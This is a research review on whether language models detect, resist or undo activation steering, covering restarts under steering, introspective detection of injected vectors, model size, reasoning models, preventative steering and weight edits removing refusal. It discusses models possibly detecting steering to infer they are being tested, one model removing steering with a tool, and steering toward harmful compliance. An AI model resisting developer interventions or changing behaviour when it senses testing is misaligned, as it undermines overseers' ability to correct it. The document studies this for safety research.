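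A rough calculation shows how little the restarts achieve on average. Steering lowered the score of the first attempt from about 91 to 26, a loss of 65 points. In the episodes used for the matched-passage test, recovery was worth about 46 points. If 3.8% of responses gain 46 points, the average gain is

0.038 × 46 ≈ 1.7 points

or less than 3% of the loss. Even if every restart under the self-monitoring prompt gained 46 points, the average would rise by less than 15. The judge's scores do not measure the push on the activations directly, and the calculation leaves out silent correction, but explicit restarts clearly don't come close to cancelling the steering.

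Individual recoveries are incomplete too. The average score after a restart was 54.5, well below the 91 of unsteered answers, and the latents linked to restarting stayed more active than normal. An integrator could also leave a remainder of this kind if steering corrupted its sensor. Suppose the sensor misses a share c of the push:

m = y − cd

The integral rule stops changing the correction when m = 0, so y settles at cd. With c = 0.5, the controller measures no error even though half of the push remains. The steering vector may have a similar effect if it makes a digression seem relevant to the model. But a loop like this would still remove the other half of the push in every answer, not just in the occasional answer where the model restarts.

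The observed behaviour resembles unreliable error detection. When steering pushes the text off topic, Llama usually continues without interrupting itself. When it does interrupt itself, it starts again with the steering vector still applied. The prompt makes these interruptions more likely. McKenzie and colleagues compare ESR with the way people bring their attention back to a task, and cite a theory that the brain does this using a simplified model of its own attention. Their experiments do not test whether Llama has a similar model of its own attention.

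A quieter controller could exist undetected in the later layers, where self-repair happens, because the calibration would hide it and the judge would not count it. To look for its opposing signal in the activations, an experimenter would have to steer at fixed strengths that do not depend on how well the model performs under steering.

### Would the model resist helpful steering?

McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering related to safety, so it is an inference that ESR would interfere with beneficial steering.

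The test with supplied text makes the inference weaker in some cases. If the model restarts because its text does not fit the question, a vector that leaves the text looking normal gives it little to react to. For example, if a developer suppressed a model's representation of being tested and the model carried on with the task, nothing in its answer would look like a mistake. An honesty vector could be different when the prompt tells the model to lie, because the honest answer would conflict with the instructions. A model that checked its text against them might go back to the lie.

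Helpful steering can work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an honesty vector reduced the rate of dishonest answers on MASK by 60% when the instructions called for dishonesty. On AuditBench, in 80% of cases, steered models confessed to the hidden quirks trained into them. These results rule out complete cancellation in the models tested, but some resistance could still have reduced the effect.

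There is also evidence that a model can respond differently to different steering vectors. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered OLMo-2-32B, an open model, in a positive or negative direction and gave it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength negative steering and about 21% at half strength. It used the tool on only 4 to 5% of turns under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. A controller that returned the model to a neutral state would have opposed positive and negative steering alike.

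This counts against the idea that models must resist all steering if they resist any. But a vector with positive valence doesn't necessarily benefit the user. A vector that made a model more cautious might well have negative valence, and the model might remove it more often than a harmful vector with positive valence. The experiment also involved a different model, and using a tool is a different act from restarting an answer.

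Some people expect the problem to grow anyway. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, notes that Llama-3.3-70B was not at the frontier even when Meta released it in December 2024, and warns against relying on steering to suppress awareness of testing. It reports an experiment that steered several sizes of Gemma 3 towards calling a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, while the larger ones became incoherent first. The post suggests that this was mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make them less sensitive to steering without involving feedback. Commenters objected that the test used only the simplest kind of steering and that better methods might still work.

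A direct test would apply McKenzie and colleagues' protocol to vectors that improve the model's behaviour, such as an honesty vector on questions where the unsteered model lies. It would compare how often the model restarts and returns to the lie with how often it restarts and returns to the truth when an equally strong dishonesty vector is applied on questions it normally answers truthfully. AE Studio says that the UK AI Security Institute is now funding further work on ESR.

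## Whether detection, size or reasoning brings resistance

People who expect steering to fail are mostly thinking of models more recent than Llama-3.3-70B. They argue that models might learn to detect steering, that larger models might be harder to steer, and that models trained to reason might correct themselves more readily. The evidence is strongest for detection, but so far detection has not made models more resistant to steering.

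### Models that detect steering

Some models can report an injected vector without any training for the task. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text, and then identified the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

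The success rate depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. An operator who steers a deployed model doesn't announce it, so this lower rate is probably more relevant. Sometimes the model reported an injection only after the vector had affected its text. In one trial it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and continued with "wait, that's odd". That resembles the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, where the generated text alone can trigger a correction.

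A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that a concept had been injected into its context, but its residual stream showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

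*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces such reports. Shortly after the layer where the vector is injected, some features become more active as the vector gets stronger. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "No". The experimenters also tested OLMo-3.1-32B at different stages of its training and found that it could not tell injections from controls until the stage where its developers trained it to prefer some answers to others. Nobody had trained it to detect vectors, so the ability to detect them can arise as a by-product of other training.

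This circuit signals that a push has occurred, but a controller also needs the push's direction to cancel it. In Lindsey's experiments, reversed concept vectors triggered reports about as well as the originals. In Gemma, experimenters steered between pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 23% of pairs the model detected the vector in both directions. A signal that fires for both a vector and its reverse doesn't show whether to add or subtract. The early features differ from vector to vector, so the network does contain the information, but the gates respond to many different vectors in the same way.

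### Better detection without resistance

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether a model that detects steering also resists it. They fine-tuned seven open models to report injected vectors and name the concept. Some training examples contained random noise or no vector, and for these the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. On 121 concepts held out of training, the best model detected 95.5% of injections. No model gave a false alarm on clean inputs.

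They then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while adding a vector for a particular wrong answer. The last two columns show how often the models gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to wrong answer before training | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
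| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five became easier to steer to the wrong answer, by between 4 and 25 percentage points.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's explanation is that the detection signal leads to a verbal report but does not feed back into the computation of the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, they followed the effect of injected vectors from layer 28 to the last layer. Vectors for different concepts started out pointing in different directions and gradually turned towards a shared one, with their cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 to about 0.75. When they skipped the layers in between and added the predicted end result at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as under normal steering. The signal is therefore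 enough to produce the report, but nothing in this pathway subtracts the vector.

This account fits the results, although the missing feedback is inferred from the wrong answers. The signal is also strongest at the last layer, when the network has almost finished computing the next token. It could most easily influence later computation through the text, but in the factual test the models answered without first reporting an injection. Asking them to report before answering would put the report in the context, where every layer could respond to it.

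The increase in wrong answers is weaker evidence than the failure to resist, because the fine-tuning did other damage. Gemma, which had the largest increase in wrong answers, fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model that recalls facts less reliably should be easier to push towards a false answer. Across the five models, susceptibility to steering did not follow detection. Qwen 2.5 7B learned to detect 85.5% of injections and became only slightly easier to steer, while DeepSeek 7B reached 50% and became much easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa name the fine-tuning as one of two main causes. Separating its effect from that of detection would require comparing the trained models with copies fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary instructions.

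The measured success rate of steering also depends on how fluent a model stays, because garbled or off-topic text did not count as the targeted wrong answer. Strong steering made the original models write such text. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. If half of a model's answers are garbled and 40% of the rest contain the targeted error, the steering succeeds 20% of the time. If training then makes every answer fluent and changes nothing else, the success rate doubles to 40%, even though the error is no more common among fluent answers than before.

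A second test, on harmful requests, has a similar problem. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 such requests. At the highest strength, the original model complied with 19% and the trained model with 55%. Without steering, they complied with 1% and 23%. Steering added 18 points for the original model and 32 for the trained one, but most of the 36-point gap between the models came from the fine-tuning.

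These results show that a model can detect a vector very reliably and still follow it. They don't show that detection makes models easier to steer. They also provide little evidence about slow feedback, because the answers were short.

Detection could still spoil a safety test even if the model doesn't resist the steering. If developers steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested and it detects the steering, it could infer that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Models trained to detect steering detect only some kinds of it, though. Gemma detected 64 to 96% of steering vectors from methods whose directions were close to those used in training, but at most 9% from methods whose directions were very different, even when the vectors were the same length.

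### Size and steerability

The claim that larger models are harder to steer goes back largely to Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusing requests, one layer at a time, and measured how much the models' choice between a refusing and a complying answer changed. The largest change at any layer shrank with size. They fitted the curve

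y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is that largest change and x is the number of parameters, in billions. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all of the decline therefore happens between the two smaller models, and the curve predicts hardly any further loss above 13B. A curve with three adjustable constants will usually fit three points well, so the formula adds little to the three measurements.

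Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it, but they did not test this. They also found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it in all three model sizes. Their explanation is that safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal, which left more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. This result fits poorly with a model that defends its tendency to refuse, because a loop that held refusal at its trained level should have opposed the push away from it, unless the loop was too slow to affect a single multiple-choice answer.

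*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* instead examined the range of useful steering strengths in Gemma 3 models. At each strength, each model was tested on five simple Python problems as well as on how often it called a caracara an owl. A strength was usable if the wrong answer was common and the code still mostly worked. The usable range narrowed as the models grew and disappeared for the larger ones. Two more questions, about geography and planets, gave the same pattern in the three smaller models.

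Commenters pointed out that the method was very simple, with a vector that came from one pair of words in one sentence. Some recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. They also suggested that simply adding a vector to a larger model's activations may push them into states that never occur naturally, so that the text becomes incoherent before the answer changes. The author agreed that the post was a warning sign and not a rigorous test, but still worried about the difference between model sizes, because the same crude method was used on all the models.

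The author's explanation is that larger models recall facts more redundantly. For example, a small model might retrieve "falcon" at one layer, which adds 5 to that answer's score, while the steering adds 8 to the score for "owl", so the model answers "owl". If a larger model retrieves the fact at three layers and each adds 5, "falcon" wins by 15 to 8, even though no layer has measured an error or responded to the steering vector. An experimenter could distinguish this from feedback by comparing the three layers' contributions with and without steering. With redundant recall, each contribution would stay at 5, while a feedback loop would increase them as the steering got stronger.

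If recall is the reason, the result may not carry over to other targets. The post suggests that an uncertain inference, such as whether the model is being tested, might be easier to change than a well-known fact. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that how well steering worked varied significantly by type across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and kinds of misalignment. Safety researchers mostly want to steer behaviours like these, so a bird's classification is not a very good stand-in for their targets.

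Narrow usable ranges also occur in small models. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.4 million steered responses with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For some of their 150 concepts, a small increase in steering strength took the output from unaffected to incoherent, while other concepts had a wide usable range. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the usable range depended on the model, behaviour and layer. Because the range varies so much among models of similar sizes, three questions are too few to isolate the effect of size.

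### Larger tests of size

In the broadest comparison since then, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and found no clear decline in steerability as models grew. They argue that the usual measure of steering strength makes models hard to compare. If the residual stream has length 100 in one model and 200 in another, a vector of length 20 shifts the first by 20% and the second by 10%. The second will then seem harder to steer even if both respond equally to the same percentage shift. In the Qwen3 models up to 14B, the same raw setting produced shifts of 12% to 27%, with no clear relation to size. Depending on which models are compared, this variation can make steerability appear to rise or fall with size.

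Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length. They also chose the layer and strength using one set of concepts and measured the effect on another. The table shows the share of concepts that passed their test. A concept passed if its vector favoured it over a control concept, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

| Qwen3 model | Same relative layer and strength for all | Layer and strength chosen for each model |
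|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

The right-hand column shows no breakdown of steering in larger models, although the middle column alone might suggest one. The average size of the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase is possible and a steep decline is unlikely. Steering also had a clear effect on all five models between 24B and 72B, including Llama-3.1-70B.

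This weakens the case from Ali and colleagues and from the Gemma experiment, since neither set the strength relative to the stream. But Wu and colleagues measured the probabilities of words after neutral prompts, which contain no fact or instruction for the vector to contradict. A single prediction also gives the model no chance to correct itself through the text it writes. Their result shows that larger models can still be steered, but not whether they recover better over a long answer.

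In longer text, steering has worked better on a smaller model. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 towards faults such as sycophancy and toxicity, using four ways of computing the vector, ten strengths and outputs of up to 256 tokens. The 7B model consistently gave better steering outcomes. The 32B model may have recovered from the steering over many tokens, but it may instead have been less sensitive to the vectors, and a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

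By contrast, two studies of smaller models found that steering succeeded more often in the larger models tested. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family grew from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, levelling off from 2.8 billion. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered SAE latents related to refusal at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. In the 2B model, 12% of the latents did not reach the required effect within the range of strengths tested, compared with under 3% in the 9B model. However, layer 20 is near the top of the smaller model and only about halfway up the larger one, so the difference may reflect relative depth as well as size.

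The evidence on size is therefore mixed, and none of these comparisons includes a model with more than 72 billion parameters. Even if interventions reliably had less effect on larger models, the cause could be lower sensitivity rather than internal feedback. McKenzie and colleagues' largest model restarted most often, but it was the only one of its size.

The abilities that a controller would need also don't clearly improve with size or capability. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections best, but among the other Claude models success was not strongly related to capability. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training, Gemma 2 9B detected slightly more injections than Llama 3 70B. Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations on request, by asking them to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Models represented the word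 less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than normal, so the suppression was incomplete. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* used a similar task on seven model families, and in five of them the newest model scored lowest. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, did best. The researchers suspect a confound, since they see no obvious reason for newer models to have less control.

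### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and often abandon an approach that isn't working. Steering might trigger the same habit. The main observation comes from *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a 2025 report by the interpretability company Goodfire, which trained SAEs on the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek R1. When Goodfire steered other models with a latent at increasing strengths, the output usually became increasingly fixated on the concept and then incoherent. With some latents in R1, the steered behaviour appeared at moderate strengths, but the model returned to its original behaviour at higher ones before the text became incoherent. For example, a latent for answering quickly shortened the model's thinking at moderate strengths.

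Goodfire's working hypothesis is that strong steering puts the model into a state that it implicitly recognises as confusion, and so it stops and corrects course. The researchers suggest that training on reasoning may encourage this. If the effect is general, they say, interventions such as suppressing dishonest answers may need more sophisticated methods. But they had not systematically investigated how often it happens or why, and their report gives no rates and no comparison with random vectors of the same strength.

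The pattern also differs from that of the controllers described earlier. An integral loop with a limit cancels weak pushes completely and strong ones only partly. R1 did the reverse over part of the range, where moderate steering worked and stronger steering did not. A loop could produce this pattern if it corrected only larger errors. Suppose it does nothing while y is below 1, and above that moves y back toward 0 by at most 2. A push of 0.8 then has its full effect, a push of 1.5 has none, and a push of 4 leaves y at 2. This reproduces the three stages. If R1 worked this way, an operator could avoid the correction by steering gently.

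The return could also happen without any correction. Later layers might respond to a latent only within its normal range, so that an extreme value no longer produces the behaviour and the rest of the stream determines the answer. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model backtracks more in its chain of thought just as the steered behaviour disappears, and whether later layers write an opposing signal at that point.

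Steering R1 can also fail simply because it starts too early. Goodfire found that steering from the first token of the chain of thought did not work, and that they had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". The researchers think that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt, and that its real response starts afterwards. An experimenter who steered only from the first token might have reported that R1 resists steering.

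Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found in one 8B reasoning model that an existing chain of thought can weaken a steering effect, while one regenerated under steering can carry it. The model's conditioning on the text of its chain of thought would explain both results. A feedback loop with a fixed reference should have opposed the steering in the regenerated text as well.

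It is not clear that reasoning training improves either detection or resistance. Llama-3.3-70B is not a reasoning model, yet it sometimes restarts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained several models to detect vectors, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B reached 94.8%, almost the same as Qwen 2.5 32B, but QwQ was not one of the five models they tested for resistance. A useful experiment would steer a model before and after its reasoning training, at the same fraction of the residual stream's norm, and compare how much of the effect remains as the answer gets longer.

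## Training as a slow feedback loop

The process that trains a language model contains an integrator, though nobody has identified one inside the model itself. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the targets in the training data. If developers steer a model while they train it, or write an edit into its weights beforehand, training can build up a correction over thousands of steps that counteracts the steering or the edit. This feedback loop is part of the training algorithm, so it would work even on a model with no goals. That makes it different from an agent resisting training to protect its goals.

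### Gradient descent as integral action

In its simplest form, training changes each weight w by the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg(t)

where g is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to w) and η is the learning rate. Each step adds to the previous ones, so w equals its starting value plus the sum of all corrections so far. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, treat gradient descent as a controller that regulates the gradient to zero, and show that it uses pure integral control. It needs integral action because nobody knows the best weights in advance, and only a store can hold w at whatever value turns out to make the gradient zero.

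Many training runs add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. In Hu and Lessard's analysis, momentum adds a second control element but keeps the integrator. *Based on What We Can Control Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) instead labels plain gradient descent proportional and gradient descent with momentum proportional-integral. The labels differ mostly in whether they describe the step, which is proportional to the gradient, or the weight, which is the sum of the steps. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, so Hu and Lessard's description fits better here.

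For example, suppose the data demand a trait, such as sycophancy, at level T = 1. The model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and a fixed steering vector supplies c = 0.6 of the trait during training. If the loss is

½(w + c − T)²

then the gradient is w + c − T, and the update becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) + η(T − c − w(t))

This is the integral rule from the toy system, with T as the reference, c as the push and w as the stored correction. With η = 0.5, w rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, approaching 0.4. The trait is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, matching the training data. When the developers remove the vector after training, the trait falls to 0.4. If they had trained without the vector, the weights would have learned a value of 1.

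The drop of 0.6 is the usual after-effect of an integral loop, but here it does not fade because the loop stops when training ends. If training resumed on the same data without the vector, w would rise to 1.

In the example, the final weight is T − c whatever the starting value, so a model that already has the full trait (w = 1) should also end at 0.4. A vector that supplies more than the data demand, such as c = 1.5, should give a final weight of −0.5. A vector that pushes against the trait, such as c = −0.6, should give a final weight of 1.6. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such a vector during training to strengthen a trait that developers want. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, but a decay rate of 0.01 would only change the final weight from 0.4 to 0.396.

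### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this after-effect without describing it in terms of control. In preventative steering, developers add the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to build it into the weights.

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen and colleagues computed it in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on two sets of answers. They had a model answer the same questions with and without an instruction to show the trait, such as "You are an evil assistant". A second model judged which answers showed the trait.

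In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 examples of malicious advice while adding the "evil" vector at layer 20 of 28. They then removed the vector and asked the model each of 20 questions ten times, and a judge scored the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Strength of the vector during training | "Evil" score afterwards |
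|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

The protective vector can also interfere with learning harmless habits. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the training answers in capital letters, a model trained without the vector wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for a model trained with the vector at strength 2.

The prediction about starting values held up well. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil, then trained it further on the same data. The score ended 61 points lower when the vector was on during this second round than when it was off. Across strengths from 0.5 to 9, the vector removed about as much of an existing trait as it prevented in a fresh model. The vector's direction also mattered. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

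In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff without making it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination. They then compared two ways of bringing hallucination down to its original level. Subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model answered reduced accuracy to 37%, whereas preventative steering kept it at 79%.

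The two methods give the same result in the linear example, because subtracting 0.6 from a weight of 1 also leaves 0.4. A likely reason they differ in real networks is that preventative steering lets the other weights adjust to the vector during training, and the deployed model then runs without it. Subtracting a vector at deployment disturbs a network that has never adapted to it.

Chen and Arditi also tried the method on harmless data, including answers the model had written itself. Training on a model's own answers should change little, because the model already produces them. But after training with the vector on, the model's sycophancy and hallucination were about zero once the vector was removed, down from their original levels. This was essentially the removal test that nobody seems to have published for a single conversation, and it showed an after-effect.

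Later results are less encouraging. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three models, at strengths from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning on data with these traits had raised their expression to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at strength 3, and how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded at strengths 0 and 3.

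| Model | Sycophancy left | Attack success, sycophancy training | Hallucination left | Attack success, hallucination training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The traits fell only partly, and the hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal happened at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effect.

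The side effect mostly made the models safer, but fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and the steering may largely have counteracted that. With the sycophancy vector, results on the safety benchmarks were mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, one measure of harmful compliance fell from 67% to 61% while another rose from 42% to 59%.

Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and steered at a single layer. Chen and Arditi steered at all layers and trained on true facts instead of answers chosen to show hallucination. Either difference could explain why Chen and Arditi suppressed hallucination much more than Tang and colleagues did on the same 7B model.

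### Where the linear example fails

Grant and colleagues' measurements show that the linear example is too simple in treating a trait as one number that a vector can supply. In that example, a fresh model's loss is lowest when c = T, and at that strength the weights have nothing left to learn. Before training, the "evil" vector reduced the loss on the evil data most at a strength of 0.75, yet at strength 1 the trained model still scored 63.3.

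The activations of the model trained at strength 2 are even harder to reconcile with the example. Without the vector, they were 7.0 units lower along the "evil" direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary training on the same data raised them by 5.7. This drop is consistent with the vector adding more than the model needed to fit the data, but the model still scored 33.3 for evil.

Training must therefore have taught part of the trait along other directions. Grant and colleagues tested this without steering, by removing the part of the training signal that lay along the vector at every layer. After one epoch (one pass through the data), the model scored 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 it reached with the full signal. Forcing that part of the signal to point away from the trait kept the model from acquiring it, and the score was 0.5. The direction can therefore control whether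 a model acquires the trait, but the model can also learn the trait without using that direction.

A second direction is enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose fitting the data requires 1 along the vector and 1 along another direction, and the intervention adds 2 along the vector. The weights then learn −1 along the vector and 1 along the other direction. If later layers can produce the trait from the other direction alone, the trait survives even though the weights have overcorrected along the vector.

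The change in refusal could have a similar cause. Suppose a hallucination vector adds 0.6 to hallucination but also takes 0.3 from refusal, and the training data reflect the model's usual level of refusal. Training would then raise refusal by 0.3 to compensate, and this increase would remain after the vector was removed. This explanation would fit Tang and colleagues' results, but they did not test it.

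Training can also make a model less sensitive to the vector. Let the later layers multiply the vector's contribution by a gain G, which starts at 1 and which training can change:

y = w + Gc

If the training target is y = 0 and c = 0.6, gradient descent lowers w to −0.44 and G to 0.74, which together bring y to 0. When the vector is removed, y is −0.44 instead of −0.6, because part of the correction is in the gain and has no effect without the vector.

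Bhalla and colleagues found signs that models can become less sensitive to a vector used during their training. They trained models on preference data that partly taught compliance with unsafe requests, while using a refusal vector to strengthen refusal. Afterwards, the vector had less influence on refusal than in models trained in other ways. Recomputing it from the trained model recovered only some of its influence. Applying the vector to the rejected answers in the data, where it could account for the push toward compliance, worked better. They suggest that models learn to compensate for a vector that opposes what the data teach.

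Preventative steering sometimes has almost no effect. In Qwen3-4B, steering at strength 3 reduced the hallucination score only from 99.2 to 98.5. The training signal along the hallucination vector had pointed slightly away from the trait even without steering, so the model was apparently learning to hallucinate by another route. Grant and colleagues propose measuring this signal before training as a check that takes little compute, though it does not always predict success. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, steering with the hallucination vector changed the signal strongly but reduced the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

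In the linear example, the source of c also makes no difference. Inoculation prompting supplies c through an instruction to show the trait, and developers remove that instruction after training. Grant and colleagues sampled from three such prompts, which prevented about as much of the trait in a fresh model as the vector did at strength 2. But the prompts lowered an existing trait by only 0.7 points, compared with 61 for the vector.

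In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra weights on the unwanted trait, keep them frozen during fine-tuning so that they supply the trait, and then discard them. Across nine setups, one version preserved the wanted traits about as well as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted ones more strongly, although the uncertainty was large.

### Steering written into the weights

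Preventative steering relies on training to build up a correction. For an edit that is supposed to last, the same process is a problem. Developers can write some kinds of steering directly into the weights, so that anyone who downloads the model gets the edit with it. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d is a direction of length one, the edit

W′ = W − a(dd⊤W)

removes a share a of what W writes along d. With a plus sign, it amplifies that component instead.

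In August 2026, Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested whether such edits survive ordinary training (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*). They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to suppress refusal or to make answers shorter. They then trained every weight of the edited models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate about 262,000 example answers, roughly 0.1% of them refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models wrote their own answers and a reward model scored them.

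The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Or RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

To compare the models, Glass and colleagues calculated how much of each edit's effect survived:

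preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit)

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is (0.96 − 0.51)/(0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47. On average, supervised fine-tuning preserved 31% of the effect on refusal and RLHF preserved 98%. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed refusal in most unedited models, so the few hundred refusals in the data had a large effect only where an edit had lowered refusal. SOLAR is an exception. Fine-tuning raised the unedited version's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, so the edited version's 62% may mean that some of the edit's effect survived.

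The brevity edit lasted better on average, but the models differed widely. The next table shows the average answer length, in tokens, when the prompt asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Or RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
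| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning preserved 73% of the effect, and RLHF preserved 103%, making answers slightly shorter still. Under supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost it all, and Qwen lost most of it, a difference of only about ten tokens. Glass and colleagues attribute the better average to the data, which contained little that opposed short answers. An integral loop would behave this way, because it corrects only deviations from its reference. But Glass and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by varying the share of opposing examples.

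The results do not show that RLHF preserves edits better in general. The RLHF run used different data, a learning rate ten times lower and fewer than half as many steps, and a slow integrator also leaves most of a push in place when it runs only briefly. RLHF may have had little effect partly because the edited models rarely refused, which left the reward model few refusals to reward.

### Recovery without reversal

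Much of the behaviour came back, but the edit stayed almost intact. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it and after the further training. Training restored 0.4% of what the edit had changed on average, and never more than 2%. In the runs where supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the effect on refusal, it restored about 1% of the change to the matrices. Training changed the matrices about three times as much along d as along random directions, but mostly in ways that didn't restore the original pattern.

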